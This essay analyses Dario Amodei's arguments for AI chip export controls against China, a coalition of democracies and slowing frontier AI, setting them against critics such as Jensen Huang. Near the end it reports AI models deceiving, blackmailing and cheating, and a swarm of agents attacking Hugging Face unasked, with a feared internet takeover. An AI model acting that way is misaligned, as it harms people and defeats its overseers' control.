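# Dario Amodei's case for chip export controls and a coalition of democracies in AI

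## The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He trained as a physicist and led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Since October 2024 he has argued, mostly in long essays on his own website, that democracies should form a coalition, build the most capable AI before any authoritarian state does, and keep the chips it depends on away from China. Anthropic itself has lobbied for parts of this programme and stands to gain from some of it, since chip controls handicap its Chinese competitors, so it helps to distinguish his writing from the company's actions.

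Amodei's argument depends on how capable he expects AI to become. He defined "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a human, on separate jobs or on one shared project. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

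Developers build such models with compute, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. If this pattern continues, whoever controls the supply of chips strongly influences who can build powerful AI. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. A handful of American firms design the best AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the machines for making them come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

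Governments intervene in that chain through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019, added AI chips in 2022 and strengthened the chip rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of compute to most countries, but the Trump administration later withdrew it.

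### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a mostly hopeful essay, but it is more guarded about peace and governance than about disease, mental health and poverty. Amodei expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but he finds no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace in the same way. AI is likely to make propaganda and surveillance, both major tools of autocrats, much more effective. He concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries.

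His "current guess" at how to do that is an "entente strategy". A group of democracies would seek a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use part of that lead to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick). It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support of its strategy to promote democracy. As the circle grew, the worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they too would be better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

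Amodei cautiously compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953, which also offered technology in exchange for good behaviour. The United States helped other countries acquire research reactors, fuel and training for civilian use, and the recipients promised not to use them for weapons. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Unlike a supplier of reactors, which can't switch them off once they are built abroad, an AI coalition could run the models in its own datacenters and cut off service to a country that broke its promises.

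Amodei hopes the coalition will bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, when liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival and Francis Fukuyama's thesis about the end of history looked plausible. Amodei imagines democracies permanently strong enough that no autocracy can conquer, undermine or sabotage them. He also expects their lead in AI to have effects inside closed countries. Democratic governments could offer information and AI services that autocracies lack the technical means to block or monitor, and dissidents might have an AI adviser better than Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević.

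This last hope is hard to reconcile with the bargain. If the government in Beijing stopped competing, it would get the medicines and the growth, but also a flow of uncensored AI that Amodei expects to help its opponents. It would also have given up its best means of resisting if the coalition later changed the terms. Amodei does not explain how the coalition could make its promise believable to such a government. He rightly says that the strategy will be very difficult and will take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance of carrot and stick, but the difficulty here has less to do with wisdom than with whether Beijing has reason to believe the promise.

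The physicist Max Tegmark soon criticized the phrase "scaling quickly" too. In *The Hopium Wars*, he interpreted it as code for racing to build AI that no one yet knows how to control, which he called a "suicide race".

In a footnote, Amodei says he takes the name "entente" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, the American policy research organisation, which he says lays out roughly the same strategy. Tegmark also mentions RAND as a user of the term. No RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared since. RAND's researchers have published other work on national AI strategy, but it does not endorse the entente. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) offers six archetypal strategies and a few steps that would make sense under any of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger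 and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, whatever course the technology takes, and says explicitly that its strategy is not a plan for winning the race. The public case for the entente therefore consists largely of a few paragraphs by Amodei.

### The fuller plan of June 2026

Amodei returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), at greater length and with more alarm. He complains that governments treat AI as a matter of trade policy, something to sell to as much of the world as possible, when they should think of it as they think of nuclear weapons. He argues that a state with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and so on. A country that faced such a rival without powerful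 AI, or with AI even three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The plan now has six operating goals, three of which are firmer versions of goals from 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would spread AI's benefits within the coalition and to developing countries, for example by harmonising their approval of new medicines. They would also defend one another and make sure they collectively had enough cyberdefences, drones, manufacturing and classified compute.

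The other parts of the proposal are new. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies would face compatible standards and regulators could learn from each other. They would plan economic support together, because a collapse in employment can spread across borders as other crises can. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it at home.

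That requirement changes what a country must do to join. Under the 2024 proposal, it had to support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, whereas under the 2026 proposal it has to comply with a set of standards. Like-minded democracies would join first, and the coalition would then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its terms, ideally until it included the whole world. Amodei writes at one point that the most powerful nations should be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". Read literally, the second half of that sentence would let a monarchy or a one-party state qualify by its conduct, though the present Chinese government seems unlikely to want to.

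In the later version of his proposal, Amodei no longer uses the word "entente" or mentions the eternal 1991, Atoms for Peace or unblockable channels of information. He replaces "robust military superiority" with mutual defence, although his reference to the Marines leaves little doubt that he still expects the coalition to be superior. Instead of talking about winning the information war, he assures members that each would keep full authority over its own affairs. He also drops "scaling quickly", which fits his argument by this time that democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully.

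The plan still has no enforcement mechanism. Amodei names no body that would judge whether a member was repressing its people, and the assurance about sovereignty leaves exclusion as the only obvious penalty. Exclusion would hurt a small country that imports all its chips but would hardly affect the United States, because the coalition would have no supply chain to share without American participation. Existing arrangements cover much less than the plan. CNAS (2026) describes Pax Silica as an initiative for coordinating semiconductor supply chains among allies, which would serve one of the plan's six goals.

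### Limits on the democracies themselves

Amodei had already discussed the risk that a leading democracy might misuse its AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. There he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. He argues that repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and that people sometimes refuse, whereas AI tools need very few people to run them. A government with such tools could get around the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence services from turning on the population. He notes that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

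Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers two of the tools he fears, mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda, always illegitimate. He doubts that existing law would prevent the surveillance. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. No agency could have sorted through all those recordings in the past, he argues, but AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

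Fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions are harder cases, because a democracy under attack may need both. The rule helps less here than it seems to, because a drone army that answers to one official could be used against foreign enemies or the country's own citizens. Asking whether it resembles something an autocrat would own does not settle whether to build it. Amodei in effect shifts from what these systems are for to how they are controlled. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee them.

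By June he had turned this into proposals for law. He would forbid the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans at home and put such weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, possibly by giving judges an "off switch". He would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private brokers for analysis. He also wants anyone facing adverse government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own. These proposals address gaps in American law, but he wants every member of the coalition to have something similar.

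### The Gulf and the Pentagon

The Gulf monarchies are a hard case for a coalition of democracies because they are rich, keen to host datacenters and on good terms with Washington, but not democratic. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, observed that confining advanced AI to a small club of US allies would exclude Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and India. India is a democracy, so a club of allies would not have the same members as a club of democracies, but Amodei's writing tends to treat the two as the same.

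Amodei is wary of datacenters in such countries but does not oppose them. He considers the danger much smaller than the one from China, because the host countries do not develop frontier models themselves. He worries that a government could seize the datacenters and use the "country of geniuses" for its own ends. In a footnote to the January essay, he grants that these datacenters might help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies control them, and that only very large ones pose much risk. On balance, he advises caution where the rule of law is weak.

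In July 2025, WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and conceded that this would probably enrich dictators. The investment can be reconciled with the part of his strategy that concerns chips and the power to run models, since a shareholder gets neither. But the strategy also treats AI's benefits as a reward for countries that meet certain conditions, and a Gulf fund that profits from Anthropic would receive a share of those benefits without having met any.

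Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested the rule. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. While no law set the line between defensive and autocratic uses, that line depended on a supplier's contract terms, which the government of the United States, the coalition's natural leader, rejected.

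### Good democracies and bad autocracies

That episode gives some weight to a blunt criticism of the scheme. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to the January essay in the American magazine Current Affairs, calls Amodei's outlook childlike and Manichean, a contest between "the Good Democracies" and "the Bad Autocracies". The article argues that authoritarianism concerns how a state treats its own people, and Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. Other countries, it argues, should worry about whether a state is aggressive. It contends that the United States has a far worse record of aggression than China, from Vietnam to the wars after 2001 to its recent seizure of Venezuela's president, and so has no better claim to hold such power.

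The article also argues that Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own protection, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. It says the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local quarrel into the First World War. It recommends that the United States instead work with China on common rules and strengthen the United Nations.

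Amodei's texts contain a partial answer to this. He puts democracies second on his list of dangers, above every autocracy except China, so he does not think that elections make a government safe. The entry conditions of June 2026 cover what a state does with AI as well as how it chooses its leaders. The distinction between aggressive and autocratic states also leaves out one of his reasons for caring about repression within borders. Today's dictators depend on people who may disobey them. If powerful AI removes that dependence, a dictatorship could become nearly impossible to overthrow, and he considers this worth preventing even if several powers balance each other and none attacks. His essay also describes Taiwan as a democracy under cyberattack, while the article compares American and Chinese conduct without mentioning Taiwan.

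He proposes fewer limits on how the United States behaves abroad. Nearly all of his limits protect a democracy's own citizens, and his proposed ban on autonomous weapons covers only their domestic use. The main exception is his suggestion that some offensive uses of such weapons should count as crimes against humanity. In the January essay, he also recommends that democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and considers the idea that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read those passages could reasonably conclude that the coalition was meant to threaten the regime's survival, and would have good reason to keep developing China's own chips and models.

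## What he has said against selling chips to China

Amodei has argued against the United States selling advanced AI chips to China far more often, and much more bluntly, than he has argued for the rest of the coalition plan. American policy changed several times between January 2025 and July 2026, and he added an argument almost every time, but his conclusion hardly changed.

### The public record

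Amodei began making this case two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, in a Wall Street Journal piece written with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) urged the incoming administration to combine faster development at home with strong export controls. They predicted that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2027 and could design new weapons. The Biden administration was about to issue its compute cap, and Trump would have to decide whether to keep it.

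At the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, Amodei asked the new government to maintain the ban on sales to China. This time he talked about repression, saying he worried about "1984 scenarios, or worse". The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei answered in an essay that falling costs were normal in AI and made the controls more important.

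He explained the reasoning in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, which published the event as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls about fourfold each year, but developers' spending rises about tenfold because smarter models are worth more. At those rates, a company that keeps up with the spending increases its effective compute fortyfold each year, compared with fourfold for a company with a fixed budget. He concluded that DeepSeek's model was in line with the usual fall in costs, and that whoever had more chips would still build the better model. He was worried, however, that a Chinese company had for the first time matched the engineering of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

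Amodei called the controls the most important policy for American national security in any field. He also described himself as a big supporter of the Biden rule, although a few weeks earlier he had told an interviewer that it was of "less immediate concern" to him. Anthropic had just made a submission to the White House. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company asked for tighter controls and for agreements between governments covering the biggest buyers, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

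The administration withdrew the Biden rule that May. In the summer it let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip with reduced performance, in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei told Axios in September that chips were perhaps the only advantage the United States had. His remark implied that American talent and ideas would not keep the country ahead, and it made each concession on chips look more damaging.

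Trump made a larger concession after a summit with Xi Jinping late in 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger processor for training and running AI models. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. The chips would travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff, and then on to China. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

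Back in Davos that month, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He also said that the heads of Chinese AI companies openly blamed the chip embargo for holding them back (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision*, 2026).

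In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on why China should not have its own country of geniuses. Amodei replied that two rivals with powerful AI might not reach stable deterrence, because neither could be sure who would win a conflict. He wanted democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when countries negotiated the rules of a world with powerful AI.

The last statement in this series came in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that nearly matched the best American ones. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026),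 and critics accused it of wanting a ban.

Amodei denied this in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and that a ban would do nothing about his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He instead called for ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against smuggling and large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

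### What became of the H200 sales

The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government was reluctant to let the chips in, and the first deliveries arrived only in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

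On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason. Nash (2026) recounts in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with an executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump vouched for him.

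A Chinese company can rent American chips in another country without importing one, which Amodei's slogan about selling chips doesn't quite cover. The government was also closing this gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in datacenters that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk of diversion.

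Congress is close to going further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the sponsors needed from the leadership. The final text had not appeared by the next day, when Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the main provisions:

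- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also addresses remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
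- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. Negotiators have since softened the ban on servicing to a requirement for American permission. Together the bills cover most of what Amodei has asked for on hardware, except that they would not in themselves prohibit the H200 sales he called crazy. This administration or a future one could license those sales again unless Congress used its 30 days to block them.

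### Three premises

Amodei gives the reasoning behind all these statements in one paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck for powerful AI. He estimates that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. If he is right on all three points, selling chips to China gives it the one input it can't yet supply for itself, when the shortage matters most.

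There is good evidence that chips are a bottleneck, though some of it is awkward for him. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. So Chinese labs badly want American hardware and have been getting it. Some of that training may have happened in datacenters outside China, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China itself. At roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that comes to between 750,000 and a million chips. Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that smuggling would be very hard once the leading companies were using millions of chips. It seems to have been easier than he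 expected, which is a reason to enforce the controls better but also to expect less from them.

He has also narrowed his claim about what the lack of chips prevents. In his July statement, he said that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and that the lack of chips stops China only from catching up completely or overtaking.

He told the Council that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei, China's main chip producer, and that the gap would close over ten or twenty years. He conceded that the controls might be stimulating Chinese chip production.

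Amodei's argument depends most on the third premise, about timing. In March 2025 he described the next ten years as the critical period. By September 2026, in a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he had shortened it to the next three to five. A shorter period helps his argument because it gives Huawei less time to catch up before the outcome is settled. But if powerful AI takes twenty years to arrive, or arrives without giving anyone a decisive lead, the controls will have pushed China to build a chip industry for little gain. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, can therefore agree with everything Amodei believes about chips and still favor selling them to China.

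### How far chips resemble nuclear weapons

In the January essay, Amodei criticises the argument that chip exports are good because they spread American technology. He writes that this is like selling North Korea the weapons and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings, a comparison that drew headlines. His point is that it matters little who made the hardware if the buyer can use it to defeat the seller.

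Given his view of what powerful AI can do, the comparison is apt in that the seller receives a single payment for a strategic asset and cannot take it back. It also shows that the H200 arrangement is confused. The 25% cut does not reduce any danger the sales pose to national security, and without such a danger there was no security reason to restrict them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons describes chips poorly, though. A warhead is a finished weapon with one purpose, while a chip is an input that Alibaba or Tencent will use mostly for ordinary commercial services. Equipment for enriching uranium would be a closer parallel, since it also has peaceful uses and governments control it through licences. One bomb can change a country's position, but one H200 changes nothing, and the effect of 100,000 depends on how many chips the buyer already has, so a licence with a strict cap may be reasonable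 for chips even though it would be absurd for warheads. The harm from a nuclear weapon is also known, whereas the harm Amodei fears depends on a forecast about AI that many in his Davos audience did not share.

The comparison can even be used against him, because many strategists believe that nuclear parity kept the peace between the superpowers. His answer to Patel, that deterrence may not hold between rivals with powerful AI, addresses this objection. That argument is much more careful than the one he made in Davos, but far fewer people will have heard it.

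### Nvidia's case for selling

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, Huang (2026) says that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Within those limits, he wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology. Selling China the H200 while American companies buy newer generations would fit this position.

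Huang's case depends on how developers choose hardware. Most write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and switching to another maker's chips takes time and money. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's products, he argues, few will put up with Huawei's less mature ones. If the United States cuts them off, they have to, and Huawei gains a protected home market, revenue for research and thousands of engineers finding the faults in its software. It can then compete with Nvidia in other countries. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang repeated the point about a protected market just before the hearing and argued that licensed sales preserve American influence. In April he had told Patel, on the same podcast, that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

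White House officials have used the same reasoning. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Even when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote-access rule in November 2026, it began by committing the United States to promoting global adoption of American technology (BIS 2026).

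Amodei replies that China will build its own chips whatever the United States sells. The H200 episode supports him. Beijing turned away most of the chips it was offered, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better American hardware. A government that rations imports can let in enough chips to relieve its labs' worst shortages while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. The United States would then supply compute when China most needed it, while doing very little to keep China dependent on American chips.

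Huang could answer that the controls led China to distrust American suppliers. That is probably partly true, but China set targets in 2015 for making its own chips, seven years before the US restricted AI chip exports. Amodei and Huang both accept that the controls encourage Huawei, but they disagree about how much, and about whether the decisive years will come before or after Huawei catches up.

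The lost-revenue argument looks weak for now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion off Nvidia's datacenter revenue next year, but Kress told investors that the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. A company that can't meet demand loses little when it gives up one market. If datacenter spending fell, Huang's argument would be much stronger.

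Countries other than China are a harder problem for Amodei. At the Council on Foreign Relations, its president, Michael Froman, asked him whether countries outside the top tier of the Biden rule would turn to China. Amodei answered that they could still have very large numbers of American chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed that they were not fronts for China, and that Chinese chips were much worse. The November rule tests that answer in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia could lose customers to rival chipmakers.

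### Whose interests the controls serve

Critics say Amodei holds his position because it suits his company. The controls slow down Chinese labs, which often give away models that do much of what Claude does. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei's proposals served commercial interests. American supporters of open models made a similar charge in July. Amodei denied that Anthropic was trying to shield its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

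The controls help Anthropic, and action against distillation would too. But Amodei has rejected the measure that would have helped it most directly, a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would have stopped American businesses from replacing Claude with something cheaper. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies without making anyone safer. Anthropic has also refused to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which he says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

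His attacks on Nvidia also carry a commercial risk. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it supplies some of the chips Claude runs on. Two months later, in Davos, Amodei called Nvidia's most valuable new export licence crazy. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out the conflict the next day. Huang has at least as much at stake on the other side. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Each man recommends the policy that benefits his own company, so comparing their motives can't determine who is right about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly Huawei will catch up.

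## How keeping chips from China is supposed to make AI safer

Amodei has two reasons for keeping chips from China. He fears what an authoritarian state could do with the best AI in the world, which is the usual reason for denying a rival a strategic technology. He also thinks American companies would build AI more safely if China were far behind, because they could then take their time.

### The danger of an authoritarian lead

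Amodei's first fear is that an autocracy could use AI to control its own people, replacing human enforcers who might disobey. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines AI that breaks into any computer system, reads everyone's communications and lists all the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. Chatbots could draw on years of conversations with their users to shape those users' opinions, and armed drones could follow every citizen. The population would have no powerful AI of its own to resist with, so such a regime might never fall.

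A government can use AI to repress its own people even if its models are a year or two out of date, so China would not need to lead the world in AI to do this. Amodei grants that such repression may be the default outcome there. Chip controls might delay it, since watching 1.4 billion people would take a great deal of compute, but an American lead would not in itself protect people in Xinjiang.

The case for staying ahead depends on the threat to other countries. If one state's army had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and its neighbours had nothing similar, Amodei thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He argues that the neighbours' own drones and cyberdefences would work only if they had comparably powerful AI behind them. Even a balance might not last, because each generation of AI can help design and train the next. A country with better AI does research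 faster, gets the next model sooner, and may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch it.

It is uncertain how far this loop would widen a lead. AI systems doing research need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do, so a million more of them sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting. Rivals can also steal or distil the leader's models. If the loop does need many chips, that supports Amodei's case, because export controls would also slow it in China.

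Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons, the obvious protection against conquest, would still work. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. And an attacker might bet that a democracy would not use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. Amodei offers these as possibilities, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume deterrence will hold, so he recommends that nuclear-armed democracies strengthen their deterrents against these threats.

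### Spending a lead on care

Amodei also fears AI that democracies build themselves. He says training a model is more like growing something than building it, and developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. He expects training to produce many strange behaviours, some persistent and destructive, though he rejects the theory that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Developers need time to find and remove these behaviours, and he admits that taking this time is in "genuine tension" with democracies' need to stay ahead.

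Amodei had explained how he hoped to ease that tension a year earlier, in a February 2025 interview with *ChinaTalk*, a podcast and newsletter about China (Schneider, 2025). Schneider asked how someone who had warned against racing came to support export controls. Amodei said he was still worried about a race, above all one in which the United States and China were neck and neck, because neither could then risk slowing down. Opponents of any American safety law would say that China would jump ahead, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them.

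A country can stay ahead in AI by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, whereas chip controls widen the lead without requiring the leader to rush. Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own AI safe. He later repeated this reasoning in an Axios interview that Finviz carried in early 2026, saying that cutting off China's chips would provide "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers.

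The buffer is the time left for safety after subtracting the margin a country wants to keep from its lead. In Amodei's example, a two-year lead and an eighteen-month margin leave six months for safety. A one-year lead with the same margin leaves none. The buffer shrinks proportionally faster than the lead, and controls that add a few months to a short lead might add no time for safety. He has not said how large the margin should be, except that democracies should still "comfortably beat the autocracies".

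The lead over China also has to be used for safety, and no single company can make that happen. If Anthropic had stopped for six months in 2025, its American competitors would have carried on, and the United States as a whole would have been no more careful. Amodei told Schneider that one law can bind all the Western companies, while no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments. In January 2026 he proposed a common legal framework for the companies, but export controls do nothing to create one. Congress could pass the controls without the safety rules, and American companies would then have a longer lead over China but keep racing each other. By June, Amodei was writing that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough".

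Anthropic's policy paper, which sets out two scenarios for 2028, starts from the competition with China. The company states that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei wants democracies to have an advantage partly so that they can use some of it up.

### From "scaling quickly" to slowing down

Amodei has become willing to use up much more of the democracies' lead over China. The entente strategy of October 2024 called for "scaling quickly" and did not mention slowing down. In January 2026 he still called stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to do otherwise. Chip controls would allow only "a slight moderation" of the pace.

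In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He noted that less serious incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

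He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. The models of 2023 could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This view is convenient for him, since his company grew enormously in the meantime, but it makes sense. If time is most useful shortly before AI reaches those levels, a country should save its lead until then.

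Pacing, as he calls it, would limit the rate of improvement without halting it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it raises legal difficulties.
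3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That day he also announced a delay to Anthropic's next big training run and proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

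So Amodei still holds the geopolitical premise he held in January. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), his new limit is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Taken literally, that would let them use up the whole lead, whereas he had once suggested using a quarter of it.

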